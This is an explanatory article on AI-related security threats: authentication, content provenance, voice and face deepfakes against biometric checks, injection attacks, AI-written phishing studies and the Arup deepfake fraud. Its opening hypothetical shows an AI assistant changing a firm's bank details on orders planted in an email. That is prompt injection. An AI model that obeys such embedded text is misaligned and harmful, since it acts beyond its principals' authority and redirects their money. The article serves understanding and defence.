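# Security threats to and from deployed AI systems: authentication, content provenance and manipulation

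## Basic ideas: identity, authenticity, instructions and risk

Much of security depends on judging whether a person is who they claim to be, whether a document or picture is what someone says it is, and whether an instruction comes from someone entitled to give it. Deployed AI systems, meaning models that companies and the public already use, make all three judgements harder. Anyone can now use software to imitate a voice or produce a convincing document. Firms have also connected models to their mailboxes, files and payment records, and outsiders can try to manipulate those models. The subject therefore covers both attacks that people carry out with AI and attacks on AI systems themselves.

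In a hypothetical firm, an accounts clerk gets a call from someone who sounds exactly like the director and asks her to pay a new supplier £40,000 before the end of the day. A few minutes later she receives a photograph of a signed contract with that supplier. Meanwhile the firm's AI assistant, which can read the accounts mailbox and edit the payment records, opens an email from a company the firm has dealt with for years. The sender has written one line for the assistant rather than the clerk, asking it to change the bank account on file, and the assistant does so.

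The clerk has to decide whether the caller is who they claim to be, whether the photograph is what it is said to be, and whether the email is an instruction to be followed. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, the contract could be forged even if the director is really on the phone.

### Is this the person?

Authentication means checking that whoever is asking for access is the person or program already registered under that identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses a narrower definition in its *Glossary* for digital identity, where a claimant authenticates by proving control of an "authenticator", such as a password or a cryptographic device, that belongs to a registered account. The check therefore establishes only control of the password or device, so a thief who has stolen it can also pass. NIST also limits these definitions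 to human beings, so a firm that gives its AI assistant its own login has to extend them to cover software.

Identity proofing comes earlier, typically when someone opens an account, and establishes who that person is. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) describe an applicant who gives evidence, such as a driving licence, to a credential service provider, the organisation that will run the account. The provider narrows the claimed identity down to one person among all those it serves. It then checks that the evidence is genuine and accurate, and that the applicant is its rightful owner. It registers a password or device to the new account only after these checks.

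Authorisation is the decision about what an authenticated person or program may do.

The clerk can go wrong at any of these points. If the fraudster registered as a supplier with another company's papers, proofing failed at registration, and every later login will succeed because the fraudster is the registered holder of the account. If an impostor with a cloned voice passes as an honest supplier, the clerk's authentication has failed. And if the firm's rules require a second signature for anything above £10,000, the clerk should refuse a larger request that lacks one, even when the caller really is the director.

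Recognising a familiar voice is an informal kind of authentication. Some organisations do this formally with biometric checks, which compare a caller's voice or face with a stored sample. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) warns that synthetic voices, images and video may fool these checks, and may also trick people into helping a fraudulent payment go through.

### Is this the thing it is said to be?

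People who call a picture "real" may mean any of four things. Integrity means that nobody has changed the file since a given moment. Provenance is the record of where the picture came from and what was done to it. Authenticity means that the picture is what its sender presents it as. Truth means that the claims made in it or about it are correct.

Suppose the photograph on the clerk's phone is genuine, but the director took it two years ago, of a contract that has since expired, and the caption reads "signed this morning". The file has integrity because nobody has altered it. Its provenance is known if the director's phone recorded the date and device and that record was preserved when the photograph was sent. The caption is false because nobody signed anything this morning. Authenticity is harder to judge, because the picture is authentic as a photograph from the director's phone but not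 as evidence of a contract signed today.

Official definitions tend towards the first of those readings. NIST's glossary defines authenticity as "the property that data originated from its purported source", and its 2024 report uses "content authentication" to mean establishing that content is not synthetic. The photograph meets both definitions. The clerk needs to establish authenticity in the wider sense, but she cannot do so from the file because the false part is in the caption. NIST acknowledges that content can look legitimate by technical measures and still create a false sense of trust when someone takes it out of context.

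Truth and authenticity are also separate in written documents. A supplier's genuine letter can contain a lie about a delivery, and a forged invoice can state the correct sum. *Authenticity Debt and the Synthetic Content Threat Landscape* (2026), a paper on how companies govern generated content, has a slightly different set of four: authenticity, provenance, integrity and accountability. Accountability, or who answers for the content, is sensible for a company to track and easier to record than truth, but the clerk can't use it to determine whether there is a contract.

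### Hashes and digital signatures

Mathematics can help verify a file's integrity and, up to a point, its origin. The basic tool is the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest or fingerprint. The same file always gives the same digest. NIST calls the functions approved in its hash standard secure because nobody can feasibly construct a file that matches a given digest or find two different files with the same digest. If a forger changes a single digit in a contract, its digest will almost certainly change.

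A digest on its own protects very little, though. As NIST points out, a forger who changes the file can simply compute a new digest and overwrite the old one. A digital signature closes that gap by bringing in a secret. It works like this:

1. The director's software generates a pair of matching keys. He keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public key.
2. When he signs the contract file, the software computes the file's digest.
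3. From the digest and the private key it computes the signature, and sends it along with the file.
4. The clerk's software computes the digest of the file that arrived, using the same hash function.
5. With the director's public key, it tests whether the signature fits that digest.

The test fails if anyone has altered the file or if the signature was made with a different private key. If the signature passes, the clerk can therefore be confident of who signed the file and that it has not changed since signing, the two assurances that NIST's *Digital Signatures* lists.

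A signature does not hide the contents of a message, and NIST notes that it does not protect against replay. A signed order to pay £40,000 will pass verification again if someone resends it a month later, unless the order carries a date or serial number that the software checks. A signature also does not make a statement accurate. NIST compares it to notarisation, because the signer vouches for a record at a certain time but may still be mistaken. If the director's phone had signed the old photograph, the signature would pass verification and the caption would still be false. Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching signed provenance records to media files, have the same limit.

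A certificate usually shows whose key it is. In it, a certificate authority states, under its own signature, that a given public key belongs to a given name. The clerk's software accepts the authority because its makers built in the authority's key, or because another trusted authority vouches for it. The signature still depends on identity proofing, which is the work of establishing who the applicant for a certificate is.

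Messaging services often compress images, which is a problem for cryptographic hashes because a compressed copy has a completely different digest even though it looks the same. Perceptual hashing is designed to give similar files similar fingerprints. This makes it useful for finding the original record of a picture that has lost its labels, but unsuitable for proving that nothing in the picture has changed.

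### Error rates

A signature check either passes or fails, but voice checks and detectors of generated images mostly produce a score, so someone has to choose the threshold at which a score counts as a positive result.

Suppose the firm's bank tests its voice check with 200 calls from impostors and 1,000 from real customers. At the first threshold, the check lets in 4 impostors and turns away 30 real customers. Its false accept rate, the share of impostors it lets in, is 2%, and its false reject rate, the share of real customers it turns away, is 3%. A stricter threshold might let in only 1 impostor (0.5%) but turn away 80 customers (8%). Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other, so lowering both requires a better check.

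A 2% rate offers much less protection if the attacker can keep trying. With fifty independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, which is one reason systems lock people out after a few failures. The rate was also measured only on the impostors in the test. If those 200 callers all spoke in their own voices, the test doesn't show how often the bank's system would accept a cloned voice.

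A detector's false positive rate, the share of genuine items it wrongly flags, can be similarly misleading. (False positives harm honest people, whereas false accepts benefit the attacker.) If the firm runs 10,000 incoming photographs through a detector and 100 are fake, a detector that catches 90 of the fakes and has a 5% false positive rate will also flag 495 of the 9,900 genuine pictures. Only 90 of the 585 flagged photographs, or about 15%, are fake, so most of the clerk's suspicions will be wrong even though the detector rarely errs on a genuine picture.

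The detector's accuracy hides this problem, since it gives the right answer for 9,495 of the 10,000 pictures, or 95%. A useless detector that never flagged anything would reach 99%, because nearly all the pictures are genuine. NIST cautions that accuracy can mislead badly when one class far outnumbers the other. A detector's figures mean little without its false positive rate and some idea of how common fakes are.

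### Is this an instruction to be followed?

None of these checks establishes whether the assistant should follow the email's instructions. Even if the email really came from the company in the address line, with a valid signature and unaltered text, the assistant should not have changed the bank details. The sender is entitled to write to the firm and send it invoices, but nobody has authorised the sender to direct the firm's staff or software.

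A clerk who reads a letter saying "change our bank details at once" easily recognises it as a request from outside, which she can follow up or ignore. A language model receives its user's request and the text of the email as parts of one input, and it may act on a sentence in the email as though the user had written it. Prompt injection is an attack that exploits this, using text or other input to make a model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. The damage depends on what the model can access. Because the assistant had access to the payment records, it set up the firm's money to go to someone else. Without that access, it could still have produced a misleading summary.

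### Threat, vulnerability and risk

A threat is a person, group or event that could cause harm, in this case the fraudster. A vulnerability is a weakness that the threat can exploit, such as a habit of releasing payments after only a phone call. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. Under NIST's definition, a risk assessment uses analyses of both threats and vulnerabilities and considers the protections already in place or planned.

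Suppose, for illustration, that the firm faces one serious attempt every two years, one attempt in five succeeds, and each success costs £40,000. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × £40,000, or £4,000 a year. If the firm then requires the clerk to call the director back on a known number before paying, and only one attempt in fifty succeeds, the expected loss drops to £400 a year at the same rate of attempts. If voice cloning later makes the fraud so cheap that the firm faces five attempts a year, the expected loss returns to £4,000 even though the firm's defences have not weakened.

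Something similar happened to signatures in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The vulnerability has always existed, because it lies in the underlying mathematics, but who might find it has changed. ONCD (the White House cyber office), NSA (the US signals intelligence agency) and CISA (the US civilian cyber defence agency) had already said on 2 December that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned. By "threat" they mean something closer to risk.

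The public statements do not specify which methods are weak. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, inferred that the 256-bit elliptic curves used in many everyday digital signatures are probably broken or much weaker than engineers had thought. His main evidence is that the NSA's advisory lists algorithms operators should look for in their systems, and the list implicitly includes those curves. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already preferred larger curves and long keys, and the same preferences would have appeared even without a new attack. This is a fair objection to the list as evidence, so Valsorda's reading remains plausible but unconfirmed.

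If the signature method were broken, a forged contract would pass all five of the clerk's steps. *ML-DSA Security Considerations* (2026), a draft from the IETF, which writes internet standards, explains that an attacker with a future quantum computer could impersonate any signer whose public key people still trust. The remedy is to replace the method. NIST (2026) remains confident in its newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, and urges organisations to speed up the change. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

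### AI as tool and as target

Attackers can use AI to clone a voice for a phone call or to look for flaws in other people's software. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies argued that AI puts sophisticated hacking within reach of more people. Their warning is a forecast, and some of them sell AI models or security products, but they also see more of what the models can do than most outsiders.

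AI systems can also be attacked. A detector of fake images is itself a model, and NIST describes two ways to attack it. An attacker can insert carefully made examples into the detector's training data, or alter a finished image so slightly that a person sees no difference but the detector gives the wrong answer.

The clerk's assistant was both a target and a tool for the email's author. Once it followed the instructions in the email, the attacker could use its valid login and its permission to edit the payment records. The attacker needed neither the clerk's password nor the director's voice, and the firm's logs will show a change made by its own software.

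## Checking a voice or a face when both can be synthesised

Banks, benefits offices and border agencies often have to check the identity of people they never meet, and many use biometric verification, which compares a voice or face with a stored sample. They can use it for authentication, when a caller says he is an existing customer, or for identity proofing, when a new applicant sends a selfie and a picture of a driving licence. Both uses rely on few impostors sounding or looking much like the person they claim to be, but an impostor can now use cloning software to imitate that person's voice or face.

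### From a recording to a score

Suppose the director from the earlier example banks by telephone. The bank's voice check works like this:

1. When he enrols, the bank records him speaking.
2. A neural network turns the recording into a template, typically a list of a few hundred numbers. The network has learned from many speakers to produce similar lists for recordings of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people.
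3. When someone calls and claims to be the director, the network turns the new recording into a second list.
4. The software computes a similarity score for the two lists.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the caller passes.

The usual score is the cosine similarity, a·b / (|a||b|), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when they have nothing in common. With lists of two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) score 0. Two real recordings of one person never score exactly 1, because a cold or a different microphone changes the numbers. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such recordings typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Face checks follow the same steps with a photograph or a video frame.

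### What the false accept rate leaves out

To choose the threshold, the bank scores many pairs of recordings from different people and picks a value that very few of the scores exceed. NIST requires a false accept rate (which it calls the false match rate) of 1 in 10,000 or better. The earlier requirement was 1 in 1,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. NIST's limit applies to "zero-effort" impostors, who make no attempt to sound or look like the target.

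A test on strangers cannot predict how many voice clones will pass, because a stranger's voice closely matches the director's only by chance, while a clone comes from a speech generator that someone has fitted to recordings of the director. NIST gives this as one of its reasons for limiting the use of biometrics, noting that the rate at which strangers match "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

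Hong and colleagues trained three open-source cloning systems on 20 minutes of real speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They then tested the clones on a voice verifier whose threshold gave a false accept rate of 0.01%, meaning it would accept about 1 in 10,000 strangers. The verifier accepted 43.1% of the clones from one system, 56.2% from another and 82.7% from the third. Raising the threshold would not help much, because the most successful clones scored 0.679 on average, well inside the range for genuine callers.

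The verifier was a research model that Hong and colleagues trained themselves, although their abstract refers to commercial systems, so the percentages do not carry over to any particular bank. But the pattern also appears in *Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026). The researchers left the speech generator unchanged and adjusted only its numerical description of a voice, starting from one of its built-in voices, until the output resembled the target. Their verifier had an equal error rate of 1.0%, meaning that at one threshold it wrongly accepted 1.0% of strangers and wrongly rejected 1.0% of genuine speakers. At that threshold it accepted 51.7% of the imitations but only 1.4% of the built-in voices. At a looser threshold, with a 5% false accept rate, it accepted 89.1% of the imitations and 2.7% of the built-in voices. The built-in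 voices are just as synthetic, so the imitations get past the verifier because they resemble the target. The study covers only one generator and did not test a separate detector of fake speech.

### Presentation attacks and injection attacks

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows something fake to the sensor. For faces, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) lists printed photographs, masks and images on another device's screen. For voices, the equivalent is a loudspeaker held to a microphone.

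An injection attack bypasses the sensor. *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), a technical specification from the European standards committee CEN, defines it as replacing the captured sample with another before the software extracts features. In its example, a virtual webcam (a program that the computer treats as a camera) feeds a deepfake of the victim's face into a remote identity check.

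Presentation and injection attacks differ in how the video reaches the system, and the same video can be used in either. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) includes deepfake video among the presentation attacks in its certification tests, because an attacker can play one on a screen in front of the camera. Persona (2026), which sells identity checks, points out that an attacker can also inject real footage stolen from a victim, which can pass image analysis.

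Liveness tests, which the standards call presentation attack detection, look for evidence that a living person is in front of the sensor. A passive test requires no action from the user and examines the image for natural movement, depth and lighting. It can catch a photograph or a screen because both are flat and reflect light differently from skin. Injected video has no paper or screen in it, so a test that relies on those traces misses it. Kévin Carta, who directs the testing company CLR Labs, explained in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that good liveness tests now spot a screen easily, and that this gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera.

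A challenge-based test asks the user to do something unpredictable, such as turning their head or reading out random digits. This defeats a clip recorded in advance but is weaker against software that works live. Face-swapping programs can put the victim's face on the attacker's moving head, and voice-cloning software can speak any digits it receives. NIST suggests asking applicants to move an object between the camera and their face, which forces the face-swapping software to redraw a partly hidden face.

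### Checking the device

To stop injection, the verifier needs some assurance about the camera or microphone. The software can check for a virtual camera, an emulator (a program imitating a phone) or a phone whose owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. It can also ask for an attestation, a digitally signed statement about the device's maker, condition and security features. NIST lists attestation as one acceptable way to judge a sensor.

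Device checks and liveness tests complement each other. If a device check shows that the video came from the phone's own camera, the attacker has to go back to holding something up in front of that camera, which the liveness test is designed to detect. If the device check fails, the liveness test may be examining footage that no camera recorded.

Another possible check uses the slight movement of a phone while someone takes a selfie, which its accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer can record. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) tests whether these recordings can distinguish genuine sessions from attacks and one user from another, using seven classification methods and eight anomaly-detection methods. The researchers used controlled stand-ins for attacks and do not regard the benchmark as a complete injection test. An attacker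 who controls the phone's software might also be able to fake the sensor readings, so motion is best used as an additional signal, as the researchers propose.

An ordinary telephone call offers none of this. The bank receives sound from a network and cannot examine the handset, so it cannot tell a cloned voice fed straight into the line from speech picked up by a microphone.

### The test standards

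ISO/IEC 30107, an international standard for some years, sets out a framework for detecting presentation attacks and rules for testing and reporting. Its first part identifies nine points at which someone could attack a biometric system, but the series covers only attacks at the sensor. A product can therefore pass an ISO/IEC 30107 test even if no one has tried to inject a video.

CEN wrote the specification CEN/TS 18099 to fill that gap. It separates the method of injection, such as a virtual webcam, from the "instrument", the fake or stolen sample the attacker injects, and treats defences against each separately. A defence that recognises deepfakes may still miss stolen footage, and one that blocks known virtual cameras may miss a new one. Testers rate an attack by the time, expertise, equipment and product knowledge it requires, and by how hard it is to obtain the victim's biometric data.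 They must also test the system with genuine users, because a system that rejected everyone would stop every attack.

CEN approved the specification, CEN/TS 18099, in October 2024 for a provisional three years. It leaves out cryptographic features such as secure chips, although much of the trust in an attestation depends on them. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a first working draft of an international version, builds on the European text. European rules for identity proofing already refer to CEN/TS 18099. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics* notes that the telecommunications standards body ETSI requires independent injection testing under the specification. In the United States, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies identity services against NIST's guidelines, has added injection detection to its criteria, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity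 certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

Vendors have begun to advertise their results. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's face check blocked every injection attempt over 40 days of independent testing while rejecting 1.3% of genuine users. The result is worth following up, but a count of blocked attempts does not give an error rate for other attacks. The test would reveal much less if the attempts were all variations on one virtual camera than if they used different methods.

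### How well detectors recognise synthetic speech

When the bank can't control the microphone, it can add a second model that detects whether speech is human, regardless of who is speaking. ASVspoof, a series of research challenges, is the best-known public test of such detectors. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the fifth edition, which used recordings from about 1,900 English speakers on many kinds of devices. Earlier editions drew on about 100 speakers recorded in an echo-free room. Contributors produced fakes with 32 attack methods and tuned them against stand-in verifiers and detectors. Some attacks also used adversarial filters, which alter the sound to mislead a model, with one filter targeting detectors and another targeting verifiers.

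The evaluation set has 138,688 genuine recordings and 542,086 fakes. It uses 16 attacks absent from the training data, and many of the recordings were compressed as they would be in telephone or internet calls. The organisers' verifier had an equal error rate of about 5% against strangers' voices and much higher rates against the fakes.

An equal error rate treats both mistakes alike, so the organisers ranked detectors by a weighted cost:

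cost = 1.9 × (share of genuine speech rejected) + (share of fakes accepted)

The weight of 1.9 is based on the assumptions that 5% of recordings are fake and that accepting a fake should be penalised ten times as heavily as rejecting a real speaker. Genuine recordings are then 19 times as common as fakes, and dividing 19 by 10 gives 1.9. Wrongly rejecting genuine speakers therefore carries almost twice the weight of accepting fakes, despite the tenfold penalty.

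In the full results from 53 teams, Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2026) found that many detectors did well, but that they did worse against adversarial attacks and neural compression (which uses a neural network to shrink the audio). Detectors have improved a great deal since the challenge. *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026) gives an equal error rate of 0.14% for the company's model on the same evaluation data, compared with roughly 2.5% for the best challenge entry. It also cites an academic leaderboard on which four other commercial detectors score between 0.38% and 0.79%. The comparison with the challenge entries is loose, because some teams could train only on the organisers' data.

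These are very low rates, but the fakes in ASVspoof 5 date from 2024 or earlier, and an attacker can use a newer generator. Hong and colleagues' detector had an equal error rate of 0.83% on fakes from the three cloning systems it had trained on, but 24.84% on speech from eight newer systems. The test of newer systems used only 326 clips, 169 of them synthetic, so chance could shift the result by six or seven percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the increase. Many of the clips came from closed or demonstration-only systems, whose makers have an incentive to publish their best samples. Noise raised the error rate from 0.83% to 16.24%, but training on noisy speech brought it back down to 2.55%. Developers cannot train in the same way on speech from a generator that has not been released yet.

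The bank runs the two models in sequence, so a clone has to pass both. If their errors are independent, a verifier that accepts 82.7% of clones and a detector that misses 0.83% would together let through about 0.7%. With a detector that misses 24.84%, about 21% would get through, and at that setting the bank would also turn away a quarter of its real customers.

### Can a voice still authenticate anyone?

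EPIC, a US privacy group, argued in comments to NIST that AI will make biometrics an increasingly weak guarantee of identity. Applied to voices, the argument is that a voice can no longer authenticate anyone, because an authentication factor must be hard for others to copy, and voices are public and cheap to clone.

Cloning a voice can take little speech, time or money. Hong and colleagues list an open-source system that needs between 30 seconds and two minutes of speech and about ten minutes of training, and a commercial service that costs about $0.73 per voice. But their own clones used 20 minutes of speech, and a clone made from 30 seconds may pass less often.

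A director who gives conference talks has plenty of voice recordings online, but many private customers have none. The lack of recordings limits large-scale attacks more than it protects any one customer, because a fraudster can phone a particular customer and record the call.

The dispute is over whether an authentication factor must be hard to copy. A password must be, because it is worthless once someone else knows it. Faces have never been secret, however, and a biometric check has always depended on a living person being present. On this view, a copy does no harm as long as the verifier can tell it from the original. ID R&D's *A closer look at a Vice.com account of a synthetic spoof* makes this argument for the industry and treats spoof detection as a separate layer with its own error rate. The company reports a false accept rate of about 1 in 50,000 for voices in mobile apps, "five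 times better than a 4-digit PIN code", but concedes that voice authentication over a phone call has limitations.

The comparison with a PIN is misleading because one in 10,000 is the chance of guessing a PIN, and an attacker who has heard the customer speak does not have to guess. Liveness detection is a valid answer in principle, but security then depends entirely on the detector, which has only audio to work with over a telephone line. With rates like the 24.84% above, audio alone is not enough to protect a valuable account.

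The other reply is to combine voice with a second factor. Suppose 2% of attackers steal the director's phone, and the bank requires both the phone and his voice. If the verifier accepts 56.2% of clones, about 1.1% of attackers now succeed, so the voice check reduces successful fraud by about 44%. It would stop nearly every attempt by a thief who finds the phone but has no clone. Because a voice check still keeps out unprepared impostors, the conclusion that a voice can authenticate no one is too strong. It does hold for a voice used alone, over the telephone, against a prepared attacker, and Hong and colleagues likewise conclude that voice checks need to be combined with other factors.

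### What NIST permits and forbids

NIST's guidelines, SP 800-63-4, are written for US federal agencies, though many private organisations follow them. They treat logging in and remote proofing differently.

| | Authentication | Remote identity proofing |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Forbidden | No ban in the rules on biometrics |
| Face | Only together with a physical authenticator | Allowed with the applicant's explicit consent |
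| Strangers accepted | At most 1 in 10,000 | At most 1 in 10,000 |
| Genuine users rejected | Should be under 5% | At most 1% |
| Liveness test for faces | Required; should accept under 7% of attacks | Required; must accept under 7% of attacks |
| Injection | Verifier should check the sensor and device | Provider must use controls such as virtual-camera detection |

NIST's authentication volume states that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST gives no specific reason for the ban. Its general objections to biometrics, including that biometric characteristics are not secret and that people can often obtain them online, also apply to faces. A plausible reason for banning voice but not faces is that nothing checks a caller's microphone. The proofing volume has no such ban, but this makes little practical difference because proofing usually means matching an applicant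 to an identity document, and a driving licence has a portrait but no voice recording.

NIST does not allow a face to be the only factor for logging in. The user also needs a physical authenticator, such as a phone that holds a passkey (a cryptographic login key), and the service must always offer a way to log in without biometrics. A face alone would be too weak because a liveness test may accept up to 7% of attacks. At that rate, if each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 52% chance of getting through within ten tries, which is how many consecutive failures NIST allows before the system must impose a delay. Requiring the device stops an attacker who doesn't have it from making any attempts. NIST also recommends comparing faces on the user's own device, since a central system can be attacked on a larger scale.

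The final rules are stricter than the draft. The draft, as quoted in comments by the face-verification company FaceTec, only recommended a liveness test for authentication and aimed for fewer than 15% of attacks to succeed. FaceTec wanted the limit to be zero.

For remote proofing, the provider must analyse all images and video it receives for signs of forgery. It must test its automated tools on both forged and genuine media and, on request, tell the services that rely on it how often the tools miss a fake. If an employee conducts the check by video, the provider must train that employee to notice delays, poor synchronisation and inconsistent skin tone, and include random requests, such as asking the person to put an object in front of their face. NIST acknowledges that liveness tests and live capture of documents are "not sufficient to address all possible cases" of injection and forged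 media.

The proofing rules set their loosest limit for document checks. Automated checks may accept up to 10% of forged documents, compared with 0.01% of strangers for the face match. An impostor doesn't need a deepfake if he puts his own photograph on a forged licence in the director's name. He can sit in front of a genuine camera and pass the liveness test, and his face will match the licence.

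## Persuading people to hand over access

An attacker who cannot get past a bank's voice check or liveness test can look for a person who will give them access. AI has made it cheaper to deceive such people: customers who type passwords, help-desk staff who replace lost ones, managers who approve payments, and recruiters who arrange accounts for new employees.

| Attack | What the deceived person does | Step that fails |
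|---|---|---|
| Tailored phishing email | Types a password or code into a copy of the login page | Authentication: the attacker presents the real password |
| Cloned voice on a call | Treats the caller as someone they know | Authentication, done informally by ear |
| Live video impersonation | Makes a payment for faces they recognise | Authentication by eye, then authorisation of the payment |
| Help-desk reset | Registers a new phone or password for the caller | Account recovery, which is identity proofing done a second time |
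| Applicant with a false identity | Hires the applicant and opens an account | Identity proofing |

### Tailored phishing emails

A phishing email imitates a message from a trusted sender to get the recipient to click a link or give something away. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient. Tailoring used to take a person's time, so attackers saved it for valuable targets. Several experiments have tested whether a language model can do the tailoring instead.

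An early study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023), found that 30–44% of recipients clicked the link in phishing emails written by GPT, compared with 69–79% for emails that people had designed using a set of persuasion rules.

A year later the gap seemed to have closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails and split them at random into four groups. The first group received an ordinary scam email, and 12% clicked. Human experts wrote the second group an invitation to a research project, and 54% clicked. For the third, a tool built on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email with no human help, and again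 54% clicked. In the fourth group a person could correct the tool's work, which raised the rate only to 56%.

The tie is imprecise because each group had about 25 people, so chance could hide a true difference of more than 25 percentage points between two groups. The experiment also compared AI emails tailored to each person with a single good email that the experts wrote for their whole group.

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university, with emails tailored by either a human or one of several models. The human, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing, used the same kind of public information as the models and spent seven minutes on each target.

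| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored by the expert | 99 | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |

Here the expert clearly won. But the models were small enough for an attacker to run on their own hardware, and in a brief side trial ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. Both experiments used models well behind those of late 2026, so the expert's lead may have shrunk or disappeared.

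Czybik and colleagues report that tailoring nearly tripled the click rate. This probably overstates the effect, because most of the generic emails went to employees about whom a web search found nothing, and those employees clicked less often. Among employees with some public information, about 7% clicked the generic AI-written email and about 5% the generic human-written one. Compared with those rates, tailoring raised clicks by a factor of 1.5 to 2, though only about 300 of these employees received each generic email. Among employees sent tailored emails, those with the longest profiles clicked least, at 6.3%, apparently because the models paraphrased the details until the emails became vague.

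Automated phishing is still cheaper per click than phishing by an expert. At about $0.03 per email and a 10% click rate, each click costs the attacker around 30 cents, whereas the expert spent about 29 minutes of skilled work for each click.

All these rates depend on the setting. The university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the figures. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) reports a test in which 108 older volunteers in California were sent 268 AI-written emails, and 12 of the volunteers (11%) clicked. The test did not include human-written emails, so it does not show that AI made the fraud more effective. A click is also only the first step, since the victim still has to type in a password or open a harmful file.

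Filters offer uneven protection. When Czybik and colleagues put 3,949 of their emails through the university's commercial filter, it flagged one. Language models may do better. In the 2024 experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. But with only 18 legitimate emails, a detector that wrongly flagged 15% of genuine mail would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing them all.

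### Can people hear the difference?

Listeners on a telephone call often have to authenticate the caller by ear. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested how well people do this. They cloned the voices of 220 people with a cheap commercial service, using two recordings of each person.

In the first experiment, 304 listeners who had not been told about AI heard pairs of clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. The median listener judged a clone and its real speaker to be the same person 83% of the time, but confused two similar-sounding strangers only 11% of the time. In the second experiment, another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real. They correctly identified 61% of the clones as fake and 67% of the real voices as real. At those rates, a clerk who hung up whenever a caller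 sounded artificial would miss about four in ten clones and cut off about a third of honest callers.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. Fifty listeners judged 58% of clones and 62% of real voices to be human, and a repeat with fifty others found 70% and 72%. Listeners were much better at identifying generic AI voices, which don't copy a particular person, and judged only about 40% of them to be human.

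Generic voices can fool people too. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) wrote opening lines for scam calls, with pauses and "um"s, and had both people and software speak them. Their 22 listeners correctly told human from artificial voices only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The study used two human and two artificial voices, so the result may depend heavily on those four. Still, listeners often relied on pauses and filler words to spot a human, and a scammer can type these into the script.

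Fakes could be easier or harder to spot on a real call than in these experiments. The clips were mostly short, and Barrington and colleagues found that longer clips made fakes easier to spot. The voices also belonged to strangers, whereas a clerk who has worked with the director for years may notice something wrong. But most of the listeners knew they were listening for fakes, and nobody was pressing them to make a payment. Training has helped little so far. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief practice changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech without improving their judgements.

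### The Arup video call

The best-known fraud of this kind hit Arup, a London-based design and engineering firm, in January 2024. A finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post, the message concerned a secret transaction.

Fortune (2024) reports that the employee had doubts at first but put them aside. He joined a video conference with what looked like the finance chief and other colleagues. A police superintendent quoted by Hong Kong Free Press (2024) said that everyone else on the call was an impersonation, and that the fraudsters had worked from video and audio from YouTube. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five Hong Kong bank accounts.

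The employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters, according to Dezeen, and the police received a report on 29 January. Arup said its internal systems were not compromised, as the law firm Stewarts notes. That is plausible, because the attackers did not need to break into them. The employee was a legitimate user with permission to move money, so every login check could have worked correctly.

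The employee's own authentication of the people on the screen failed. Several familiar faces are normally better evidence than one, but only if they are independent, and here the same fraudsters controlled all of them. Arup has released few details, so it is unclear whether anyone else had to approve the transfers. A second approver would have helped only by checking the request separately, rather than relying on the first employee's account of the meeting. The conversation with headquarters was a separate check, but it came after the money had gone.

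### Hired under a false identity

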